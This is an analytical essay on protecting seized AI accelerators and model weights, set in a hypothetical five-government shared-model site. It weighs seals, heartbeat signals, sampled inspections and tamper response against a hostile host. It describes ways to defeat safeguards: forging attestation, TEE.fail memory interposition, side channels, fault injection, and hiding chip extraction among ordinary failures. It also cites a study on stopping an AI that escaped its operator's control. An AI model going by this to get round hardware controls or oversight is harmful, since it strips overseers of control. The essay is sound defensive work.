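# Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response for seized AI hardware

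## What seizing AI hardware gives the holder

Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response are three ways to protect a device that an adversary may get hold of. Tamper evidence shows that someone has interfered with the device, tamper resistance makes interference slower and more expensive, and tamper response reacts to it automatically, for example by erasing the secrets inside. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe decades of such work on small cryptographic processors and examine what similar protection for AI accelerators would require. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-centre GPU, together with the memory in its package. It is far larger and hotter than a cryptographic processor and usually runs in groups of thousands.

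Part of the interest in seized AI hardware comes from plans to share control of AI among parties who do not fully trust one another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which nobody can train or run a model without every party's agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes adding a supervising processor to each AI chip, with rules that a quorum of states could set. Such a chip might refuse a large training run until several states had approved it. These are still plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives multi-party cryptographic control of training the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative", because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who manages the keys or what happens when one signatory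 fails to answer.

Even a finished scheme would leave the machines standing in somebody's territory.

### Five governments and one host

Suppose that five governments own a model together and one of them hosts the machines. The host is the holder, the party in physical possession, and the other four are its partners. The hypothetical site has 10,080 accelerators, each with 192 GB of memory, in 140 racks of 72, a layout based on NVIDIA's NVL72 rack. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, take one terabyte, and the site runs many copies at once. The weights are encrypted in storage, and the governments have split the key so that any three of them, but no fewer, can unlock the model together.

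Starting a machine goes roughly like this:

1. The accelerator powers up. Its root of trust, a small part of the chip that stores its identity keys, checks that the start-up software carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The chip signs a report on its own identity and on the software it has loaded. This is attestation.
3. The governments check the report. If at least three approve, they send their parts of the key to the machine over an encrypted link.
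4. The machine decrypts the weights, loads them into the accelerators' memory and begins to answer requests.

The three-of-five rule takes effect at the third step. After the fourth, a working copy of the model is in memory in the host's building, and it can run without the governments' keys until the next restart. If the host cuts the connection to its partners but keeps the power on, that copy can keep running. The host can also try to open the hardware and extract the weights, or it can wipe the machines and run something else.

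To make use of a chip depend on periodic approval, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the supervising processor block the chip unless it receives a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. A host that seized the chip the day after an update could still use it for nearly three months. This limit works only if the host cannot alter the circuit that enforces it.

The weights could in principle stay encrypted while the machine works, but a chip running a large model at normal speed has to work on unencrypted numbers. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, or on numbers split among several parties, but Reuel and colleagues report that even the best of them slow AI models down about a hundredfold. At that rate the 10,080 accelerators would do the work of about a hundred. Each party could instead hold a separate part of the weights, so that no site ever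 has them all, but Reuel and colleagues found relatively little work on this approach.

### Inside the rack, and where the secrets are in the clear

The holder of seized AI hardware controls its power, coolant, networks and storage. Petrie and Aarne describe an NVL72 rack, in which each tray carries four accelerators, two ordinary processors that act as host computers, and network cards. Nine switches connect all 72 accelerators to one another at high speed. One network leads to other racks, another to the internet and to the storage that holds saved weights, and a third serves a management controller that monitors the hardware. Each accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so liquid coolant runs directly to the chips. At the example site, the accelerators alone give off about 12 megawatts.

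The accelerator is a package with a processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory beside it. The die also contains small security processors. NVIDIA publishes few details about them, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how they work in the H100 mostly by watching the traffic between the chip and its software. One security processor checks the signatures on the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. Another appears to have sole access to the device identity key, a number that the manufacturer permanently burns into fuses on the silicon. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

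NVIDIA and the makers of host processors sell a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to hide data from the machine's own operator while the data is in use. In this mode, the weights leave storage encrypted, and the host processor encrypts whatever it writes to its own memory with a key that exists only for that session. Traffic from host to accelerator is also encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves the links between accelerators unencrypted, while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware encryption of those links on the later Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises one security domain across all 72 accelerators and 36 host processors of its Vera Rubin rack.

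The accelerator's own memory is the weak point. On the H100, the weights are stored there unencrypted, behind access controls that stop other software from reading them. For Blackwell, the sources conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the new generation encrypts its memory, though its experiments did not include a Blackwell chip. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in memory, assumes that someone with physical access can still recover them unencrypted even with confidential computing on. A cautious designer would assume the same until the manufacturer documents otherwise. The difference matters less than it seems, because even with encrypted memory, the die a few millimetres away has to hold the key and decrypt the weights to use them.

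None of this was designed to withstand the host government in the example. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing protects against an operator who controls the software, taps the link between host and accelerator or pulls cards out of their slots, but not against an attacker who opens the package to probe the memory or wiring inside. They call such work difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is a fair description, but a holder with thousands of chips can ruin some and still have others to work on. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that today's protected modes were not designed for sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. They propose a dedicated "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, and they expect it to be several years from production.

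### Weights, device keys and computing capacity

What the holder gains depends on what it is after, and the three possible prizes call for different amounts of work.

The weights are the easiest to lose permanently, because a thief needs only one copy. At 192 GB each, six accelerators can hold the whole one-terabyte model. That is 0.06% of the site's accelerators, and a single rack has room for twelve copies. The weights can therefore be lost if protection fails on just one of the 140 racks. Whoever has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model anywhere, copy it and pass it on. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids. They also point out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, and that a relatively small amount of further training can remove them without harming the model's abilities.

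Someone who extracts an accelerator's identity key can sign attestation reports that misrepresent a machine. The partners find the signature valid and send their parts of the key to the weights, which releases the weights to a machine built to leak them. The holder can also use the identity key to sign false reports about what the site is doing. Stolen session keys, which protect traffic between machines, would do more localized damage. In the cluster design that Petrie and Aarne sketch, one compromised device could read or forge messages from the devices that send to it. All of this depends on the partners still trusting the device, and once they remove it from their list, they no longer accept reports signed with its identity key.

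The third thing the holder gains is computing capacity. The five governments' keys do not protect it, because they lock only the shared model. The host can reset the accelerators and load its own model, or a publicly available one, without its partners' cooperation. On the H100, confidential computing is a setting that can change at the next reset. A reset clears the shared model from memory, so a host that wants both the weights and the machines has to extract the weights first.

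To deny the holder computing capacity as well, the chip itself would have to block unauthorised work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, each of which stops part of the chip when its authorisation runs out. The design could also require consent from several parties. Ansari classes such off-switches as still needing research and development. Even a finished design would take years to reach production and longer to replace the accelerators already installed.

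Chips of that kind would change the scale of the holder's task. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data may require breaking into only one device, while escaping a restriction on use could mean modifying thousands or millions. Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. This is reassuring about how much computing capacity the holder could gain, provided that the chips have a lock and no single flaw opens all of them, but it offers very little reassurance about a theft that needs only six accelerators.

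Capacity also loses value in a way that weights do not. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being used for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Large clusters also need frequent repair. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,000 accelerators, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. A host cut off from spare parts would gradually lose capacity, though the site might remain useful for years.

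### What each protection needs

Reuel and colleagues define tamper evidence as making physical manipulation of a chip detectable after the fact. The evidence may be a broken seal that an inspector finds or a signal that stops reaching a distant office. For tamper resistance, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes the US standards agency NIST on making modification "more difficult, time-consuming, and expensive". Tamper responses are automatic and range from zeroization, the deliberate and rapid erasure of keys and other secrets, to permanent destruction of the chip. All three can be part of a secure enclosure, a protective boundary around a chip, board, tray or rack that shows or senses attempts to get through it.

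| Protection | What it does | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Shows afterwards, or from a distance, that someone interfered | Someone who looks, and who can still act on what they find |
| Tamper resistance | Makes interference slower, costlier or more likely to fail | Enough delay for someone to act, or for the prize to lose its value |
| Tamper response | Erases secrets or disables the chip when it detects interference | Power, a sensor that detects the attack in time, and a trigger connected to whatever has to go |

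The delay or warning in the first two rows mainly helps people outside the building, and the partners may not be able to act in time. Only tamper response can work with nobody watching. But it has to work on the holder's premises, where the holder controls the mains supply, so Petrie and Aarne would add a battery to keep the sensors running when outside power fails.

### Covert and overt holders

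Petrie and Aarne build their threat analysis on the difference between covert and overt holders of the hardware. A covert holder tampers with it and wants to stay undetected, while an overt holder seizes it and does not mind being seen. The same government may act in either way.

The need for secrecy limits tampering. A company deceiving a domestic regulator can involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it, and can tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly claim to have lost. Larger conspiracies are possible, though. Petrie and Aarne recall that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state hiding a treaty violation might use hundreds of specialists, but it would still have to get past inspections and foreign intelligence services.

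At the example site, a covert host might report a few of the 10,080 accelerators as failed and take them to a laboratory. So few failures would be unlikely to raise suspicion. The weights would be gone, since this kind of memory soon loses its contents without power, but the identity keys would remain in the fuses. The partners can make this tactic less effective by removing every accelerator reported as failed from their list of trusted devices and insisting on seeing the broken parts.

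An overt host has no such worries. It can assign thousands of engineers to the problem, destroy accelerators to learn how they are built, and apply any successful method across the whole site. The weights and computing capacity keep their value to the host, but the device keys lose most of theirs because the partners stop trusting any machine in the building on the day of the seizure. A host may also start covertly, practising for months on a few units it has reported as failed, and then seize the site openly once it has a tested method.

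## Deciding whether evidence of tampering is enough

Suppose a host practises tampering with a few accelerators and then seizes the site. Its four partners can't enter the building, but they can withhold their parts of the key at the next restart, remove the site's accelerators from their list of trusted devices, or turn to sanctions or force. Evidence of tampering helps them if it arrives early enough for one of these steps to change the outcome.

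### Two timing conditions

The partners can help only if they finish before the holder does:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the holder needs to make use of the hardware*

Suppose the partners need 1 day to notice that something is wrong, 14 days to agree on a response and 7 days to carry it out, a total of 22 days. If the holder needs 90 days to break into the hardware, the partners have 68 days to spare. If the holder needs only 10 days, they finish 12 days too late. Faster detection would not help in that case, because agreeing on a response takes longer than the break-in. To finish before the break-in, they would have to agree in less than 2 days, since noticing and acting take 8.

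These durations are assumptions, and the holder can shorten one of them, the time it needs to break in. That time starts at the first interference the partners could notice, so it excludes earlier work done in secret. A holder that spends 80 days learning its method on accelerators it has reported as failed may cut a 90-day break-in to 10 days.

How much harm a late response does depends on what the holder wants. If the holder copied the weights on day 10, the partners can't undo that on day 22. If it spent the 10 days removing a lock on the chips' use, the partners can still end that use after 12 days. Stolen device keys are the easiest to deal with, because the partners only have to change a list. If they have agreed on this in advance, they can do it almost as soon as they notice the theft, which cuts the 22 days to about one. If a copy of the model is already running, the holder can use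 it without breaking into the hardware.

A device that has to protect itself faces a different race:

*time to sense + time to destroy < time the intruder needs to reach what the device protects*

The times here are usually fractions of a second. If a tool needs half a second to get from the enclosure wall to a wire carrying a key, a device that senses the breach within a millisecond can erase the key within a tenth of a second, well before the tool reaches the wire, but a device that takes two seconds to detect the breach will erase it too late. Petrie and Aarne estimate that active sensors respond in close to a millisecond. They warn that an enclosure that only derives its key from its own physical structure may need seconds to respond, which is too slow against some attacks.

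The main attraction of tamper response is that the partners' politics don't affect whether the device can destroy what it protects before an attacker reaches it. But however fast the device is, it won't start destroying anything unless a sensor detects the attack.

### Seals and cameras

The oldest kind of tamper evidence is the seal, which shows afterwards that someone has broken in. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) distinguishes it from a lock, which delays an intruder, and a burglar alarm, which calls the guards while the intruder is still there. A seal can be easy to break, as long as nobody can repair or replace it without leaving a trace. Some seals are metal straps or loops of wire with serial numbers. Others use optical fibre. Electronic fibre seals send pulses of light around a loop and register a cut when a pulse fails to return. Passive ones have a pattern at the end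 of the fibre bundle, which an inspector photographs and compares with an earlier picture.

A team led by Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years trying to defeat tamper-indicating seals. Defeating a seal means removing it and then putting it back, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without anyone detecting the change. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 successful attacks, at least one on every seal tested, all by simple methods available to almost anyone. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs closely. Governments were using 46 of them in nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to show that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

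| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | 43 seconds |
| Time within which every design failed | About 30 minutes |
| Average cost of tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 |
| Average cost of each further attack on the same design | 62 cents |
| Average time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours |

The times are for one well-practised person working alone. Expensive seals were barely better than cheap ones, as each extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds to these times.

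These numbers need some care because the standard of proof behind them varied widely. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston 2006) reports that the team had developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals. It confirmed 7% of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who actually used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in less formal tests. For 22%, the users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30% a briefing convinced them. The remaining 34% rest on the team's own judgement. So the team tested only about one attack in seven on people who had a chance to catch it. On the other hand, the attackers used only basic tools, and a government would have much better ones. In a separate trial, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance at picking out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with.

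Petrie and Aarne know of this work and accept that some Cold War seals can be broken, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being detected. On the Los Alamos figures, the seals add little to that difficulty. At 1.4 minutes each, one person could defeat the seals on all 140 of the example site's racks in under three and a half hours. If each of the 10,080 accelerators had its own seal, defeating them all would take about ten days of round-the-clock work and cost roughly $6,000. If tampering on this scale is hard to hide, it must be for other reasons, such as the work needed on the chips themselves, cameras, or inspectors who may arrive before the tampering is finished.

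Seals can work much better than this if people use them well. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures to about 60% of the attacks, and most of these countermeasures were changes in how people install and check the seals. For example, many inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking.

His team also built nearly two dozen prototype seals that work differently. An ordinary seal has to preserve the signs of a break-in until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide them or fit a counterfeit. The new seals store a secret number and erase it when someone opens them. Johnston calls the number "anti-evidence", because its presence shows that nobody has opened the seal. To conceal a break-in, the intruder would have to guess the number, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success if it is four bytes long. Inspectors must report the number to headquarters,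 so they cannot pretend to have checked. A seal of this kind is a small tamper-responsive device, and it has to erase the number before the intruder can read it.

Cameras fill some of the gaps. Petrie and Aarne suggest running them day and night, as nuclear inspectors do, and note that data centres typically have them already. A camera can record that a technician opened rack 57 at three in the morning, but not what later happened to a chip in a laboratory. At a site with frequent repairs, technicians also have many innocent reasons to open a rack. The footage travels over cables in the holder's building, which the holder can cut. A covert holder would then have to explain why the footage stopped, but an overt holder can switch the cameras off without needing an excuse.

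*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites and does not rely on seals alone. The Los Alamos results make any other approach hard to justify.

### Scheduled "all OK" signals

Seals reveal tampering only when an inspector checks them. To detect tampering sooner, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. The partners could send a new random number each time and require the chip to sign it with its identity key, so that the host cannot replay an old answer. A missing signal then serves as the alarm, as the missing number does in Johnston's seals, so the holder cannot suppress the alarm by blocking messages and cannot easily forge the signed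 answer that would prevent it.

If the signals are due every hour and the partners wait for 24 missed signals before they treat an accelerator as suspect, they notice after a day, as in the worked example. They could wait for fewer, but ordinary failures would then cause more false alarms. At the rate of interruptions that Meta reported for its large training run, the example site would have about five a day, or some 490 over a 90-day break-in. Not every interruption would silence an accelerator, but a host that needs only six accelerators for the weights could easily hide them among the ordinary failures.

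The partners can treat silent accelerators the same way as those reported as failed, without finding out why each one went silent. The host loses little if a failure was genuine, and nobody has to make an accusation. But this policy cannot recover weights that the host has already taken from the chip.

A host that has extracted a chip's identity key can answer on the chip's behalf, so the signals keep arriving while the chip is open in a laboratory. Location checks make this harder. Ansari describes schemes that time a chip's replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari rates the software versions as feasible in the near term. These schemes are better at showing that a chip has left the country than that it has left the building. A laboratory 20 kilometres away adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to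 the round trip through optical fibre, which ordinary network delays can hide. A host with the key can also leave another machine in the original rack to answer for the chip.

When the host seizes the site openly, all 10,080 signals may stop at once. Nobody needs a clever protocol to interpret that.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can look for evidence that signals cannot provide. Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as deployable today, though it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues as saying that more demanding inspections, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

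Nobody could take apart 10,080 accelerators on every visit, so inspectors would choose a sample at random. Let *N* be the number of accelerators, *k* the number the holder has altered, *n* the number inspected, and *d* the probability that an inspector who examines an altered one recognises it. The probability of finding at least one is roughly

*1 − (1 − d × n / N)^k*

Suppose the holder has altered 100 of the 10,080 accelerators and inspectors examine 300. Each altered accelerator has about a 3% chance of being in the sample. If inspection detects every altered accelerator examined, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it misses half the altered accelerators examined, the chance falls to about 78%.

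| Altered accelerators | Inspected accelerators | Chance of finding one, if inspection never misses | Chance if it misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 6 | 300 | 17% | 9% |
| 6 | 3,960 | 95% | 73% |

The lower half of the table shows why sampling protects computing capacity much better than it protects weights. To steal the weights, a thief may need only six accelerators, or just one if the thief can read out the weights in several rounds. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, inspectors would have to check nearly 40% of the site's accelerators.

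The calculation also depends on assumptions that a holder will try to break. It covers only accelerators that inspectors can choose, so inspectors must count any reported as lost or failed as altered until the host produces them. The sample must also be random across the whole site. If the 100 altered accelerators are all in two racks, and the inspectors save time by opening four complete racks, they examine almost as many accelerators (288) but have only about a 6% chance of picking an affected rack.

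The most problematic assumption is about why inspectors miss half of the altered accelerators they examine. If they miss them through ordinary lapses, a second visit with a fresh sample raises the chance of detection from 78% to about 95%. If the holder has found an alteration that the inspectors' instruments cannot detect, more visits do not help. Before relying on these percentages, a designer would want tests like those at Los Alamos, with skilled people altering accelerators and inspectors trying to find them without knowing which ones were altered.

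Even a modest chance of discovery can deter a covert holder that would lose a lot if discovered. A host that would be expelled from the partnership might not accept a 17% risk of discovery for a copy of one model. But a host already planning to leave has little to fear from expulsion.

### The case for evidence as the standard

Despite these limits, several researchers treat tamper evidence as the right goal. They argue that evidence is easier to provide than an automatic response and may be enough for many agreements.

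*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that tamper evidence could be sufficient "where occasional physical inspections of the hardware are possible". The report is mainly about enforcing US export controls through features on AI chips, which might have to work in minimally, covertly or openly adversarial settings. It proposes making chips tamper-evident as a relatively feasible next step in hardening today's hardware. Later generations would move towards full "tamper-proofing", so that inspections become less necessary.

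CNAS treats tamper evidence as a step toward stronger protection. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to add adequate hardware security, and suggests that the US government decide where each chip may go based on its protection. A tamper-evident chip could go to a country that admits inspectors, while a chip going to a country less willing to admit them would need stronger protection. This seems a sensible way to match protection to risk, but tamper evidence is enough only while the receiving country continues to admit inspectors.

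Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the appropriate standard even against states. Against commercial firms and well-resourced non-state groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, and Ansari does not expect any practical protection to stop them. But this work is slow and has to be repeated for each chip. A state that cheats on a useful scale will therefore leave many altered chips, which inspectors can find by examining the hardware, cutting chips open, or comparing them with a register of every chip's location.

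The model here is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It tries to make diversion hard to hide, rather than physically impossible, and leaves the response to governments.

The sampling table supports Ansari's point about scale, since inspecting 3% of the site works well when 100 accelerators have been altered. Petrie and Aarne also expect a tamper-evident enclosure to be faster and simpler to build than one that responds to tampering, because it probably needs neither a battery nor a means of destroying anything. A seal broken by accident leads to an investigation, which is less serious than losing a rack, as may happen when a response is triggered by accident.

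The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker when the host wants to steal the weights, as Ansari partly recognises. Detectors at a border may find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips are not. More importantly, weights can be copied without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Diverting uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but after a model is stolen the partners still have their own working copy. The register of chips will also balance if the host opens six accelerators, takes the weights and reports the remains as ordinary failures.

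Tamper evidence also cannot reveal a hidden weakness that was already in the chips when they were sealed, because a seal can show only later changes. A state might arrange for such a weakness to be introduced across a whole production run, during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari, writing in a different context, considers this the more serious threat from states.

### Promises about future use

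Petrie and Aarne instead base the decision on what the hardware is supposed to guarantee. If it is meant to verify what someone has already done with their accelerators, evidence of tampering is enough, provided nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If it is meant to guarantee what someone will do with them in future, the enclosure should be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around the restrictions or extract the secret keys.

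Tamper evidence is enough when the question is whether to trust a record of past activity. For example, a government might promise not to train a model above a certain size, and its chips might keep records of their work. Other governments can believe the records if the seals are intact and stop believing them if the seals are broken. Petrie and Aarne accordingly assume that a state under treaty verification will cheat covertly if it cheats at all. If a state broke the treaty openly, other governments wouldn't need verification to find out.

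Now suppose that the same government has promised that its chips *cannot* train such a model without other states' approval, even if the government later changes its mind. Tamper evidence cannot guarantee this, because the government could openly remove the restriction next year and the broken seals would only show that it had.

The three-of-five rule is a promise of this second sort, since it is meant to bind even a government that has decided to leave the arrangement. Evidence of tampering gives that promise some support against a covert host, which wants to remain a partner and so has something to lose. It gives little support against an overt host. A camera that goes dark only confirms what the other partners already know, and inspectors are locked out, so the condition under which CNAS considered evidence sufficient no longer holds. The IAEA comparison also fails here because, as Ansari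 notes, the agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything on its own.

The effect still differs among the three prizes:

| What the holder wants | What evidence adds against a covert holder | What evidence adds against an overt holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A chance of discovery that may deter; no remedy after copying | Almost nothing |
| Device keys | A reason to stop trusting the affected devices | Little, because the partners already distrust the whole site |
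| Computing capacity | A good chance of finding alterations on a large scale | A better idea of which machines the host can use, if any signals still arrive |

Evidence of tampering can become useful again after an open seizure has ended. For example, if the host returns the site after a change of government, the partners will have to decide which of the 10,080 accelerators they can use. Reliable seals might let them keep most of the machines instead of replacing them all, although the seizure will already have done its main damage.

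Ansari can still be right about treaties that the parties expect to stay in. The disagreement with Petrie and Aarne is narrower than it looks, because Ansari is mainly concerned with cheating that the cheat wants to hide, while Petrie and Aarne require a tamper response only where the hardware has to bind someone who no longer cares about being caught. But a partnership that shares a valuable model on one member's soil can't know in advance which kind of cheat it will face. If it relies on evidence alone, the partners will have to win their race from outside.

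### How quickly outsiders can act

The example allowed 14 days to decide and 7 to act, but real governments may struggle to meet that timetable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether US authorities could quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control and was running on identifiable machines inside the United States. This should be an easier case, yet the paper concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

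In a paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. The first are monitoring the system, voluntarily cutting its network access and shutting down the model. If those fail, the operator can close the whole data centre, or the authorities can try to force network companies to disconnect it. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. Each step can fail for its own reasons. For instance, compelling an unwilling data-centre operator may require going to court, which takes time, and disconnecting a site from the internet means reaching every company that provides a route into it.

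Even if the electricity company obeys an order to disconnect a data centre, the machines may not stop. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider disconnection a weak fallback at best, and think a court order is the realistic option if the companies involved will not act voluntarily.

The study is about US domestic authority and a runaway AI, so it does not show how long foreign governments would need to respond to a seizure. The four partners would have some advantages, since they know where the site is and who holds it, and they do not have to persuade anyone that a strange pattern in the logs is a sign of a dangerous AI. But the difficulties that matter most to the timing condition would be worse. The partners have no court that can order the host government to close its own data centre, and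 no authority over its electricity companies. They would also face an uncooperative operator from the start, which is only a possible obstacle in the American case.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The three-of-five key has the same gap because it determines who may unlock the model but not how to stop a copy that is already running.

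Harack, Trager and colleagues draw a similar contrast in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common purpose, which is roughly the kind of agreement the five governments have made. They judge that states could not yet verify agreements to detect and respond to computational emergencies, and that even after five years of serious effort the answer would be only "maybe". Partners may therefore be well placed to know how a shared site is supposed to operate, but still have no dependable joint procedure for when it stops doing so.

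The five governments could at least shorten the decision by agreeing, when they set up the site, that certain events automatically suspend the host's devices and stop the release of key parts. Such events could include the loss of all signals for a day or the expulsion of inspectors. Because these steps are easy to reverse after a false alarm, the partners can take them on weak evidence. But few governments would commit in advance to imposing sanctions or using force because a network had failed.

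If preparation cut the time for deciding from 14 days to one, and acting still took 7 days, the partners would need 9 days in all. That would beat a 10-day break-in with only one day to spare for mistakes. The host could still use the copies of the model already running in its building for all 9 days.

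## Making tampering slow and costly

In the last example, well-prepared partners needed 9 days to respond to a break-in that took 10. Tamper resistance lengthens the break-in by making each chip slower and more expensive for the host to open. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure "tamper-resistant" if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all, and "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker could afford to defeat it. By these definitions, a chip could be tamper-proof when the relevant attackers are criminal gangs but only tamper-resistant when they also include a government.

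A host with unlimited time will always defeat tamper resistance. The protection doesn't change after it leaves the factory, while the host practises, buys better tools and replaces each ruined chip with another from the rack. A designer can only hope to delay the host until the partners have responded or whatever the host is after has lost its value.

### Delay at the example site

The delay depends on how much of the work the host has to repeat:

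*total time = learning time + (number of chips × time per chip) / number of workstations*

Suppose the host has already learned how to open an accelerator, needs two days for each one, and has 20 workstations with the right tools and staff. Opening all 10,080 accelerators would then take 1,008 days, or about two years and nine months. By then, the chips would probably be near the end of their useful life for frontier development.

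| What the host wants | Chips to open | Time with 20 workstations | Time with 200 workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the weights | 6 | 2 days | 2 days |
| A tenth of the site's capacity | 1,008 | About 101 days | About 10 days |
| All of the site's capacity | 10,080 | 1,008 days | About 101 days |

In the 22 days that unprepared partners needed to respond, 20 workstations would open 220 chips, about 2% of the site. That protects computing capacity quite well, but the host would have the weights after two days. It can open the six chips it needs at the same time, so the delay is the time it takes to open one chip, however many others are in the building. To protect the weights for 22 days, each chip would have to take 11 times as long to open.

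The same contrast applies to cost. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes adversaries with budgets of up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation, which is about $99,000 per chip across the whole site or $167 million per chip across six. A protection that added $100,000 to the cost of opening each chip would exhaust that budget just before the host had opened every chip at the site, but would add only $600,000 to the cost of getting the weights from six.

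The two days and the 20 workstations are assumptions. Practice might cut the time per chip to half a day, and the whole site would then take 252 days. But if half the attempts ruined the chip, the host would have only 5,040 working accelerators. The weights also disappear from an accelerator's memory soon after it loses power, so a host that wants them has to attack chips that are still running. That rules out some of the slower and more destructive methods.

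### Listening, disturbing, reading and editing

Listening on the connections between chips no longer takes expensive equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors, the isolated areas that confidential computing relies on. They listened to a server's memory for under $1,000, using secondhand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack of low complexity, although the attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as the host at the example site already does.

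The attack undermined an accelerator's protection without touching the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, then passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work with no protection. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential computing should stop devices on the memory connection from leaking data, but they leave protecting data in the host processor's memory to that processor's maker. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel repeated that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same position.

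*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to the circuit that encrypts the processor's memory, so fixing it requires a hardware change, not a software update. The paper adds that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because an attacker has to install a device in the machine. This offers the four partners little reassurance, since the host employs the guards.

A covert host could use a forged report at the next restart to obtain the partners' parts of the key. After an open seizure, the partners would send nothing, so the host would have to extract the copies already in the accelerators. Data there is harder to intercept because an accelerator's memory sits inside its package and has no slot for an extra device. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers reconstructed AI models by intercepting data from memory and from the link between the host computer and the accelerator,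 and that encryption now makes this harder. They still regard the accelerator as a significant target.

An attacker may be able to infer a key without touching a wire, because a chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI on devices outside data centres, reports that designers can mask these signals, which raises the attacker's costs but is itself expensive. It also warns that trusted execution environments provide no isolation against attacks based on physics. O'Gara and colleagues add that attackers have used machine learning to defeat some established defences.

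An attacker can make a chip skip a security check by disturbing its voltage, its timing or a small area of its circuitry, for instance with a laser. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie observes that such attacks are usually unreliable even against a single security mechanism. But unreliability is a weak defence against a holder who can keep trying. If one attempt in a thousand works, each takes a second and failures do no harm, the holder will succeed in about 17 minutes on average.

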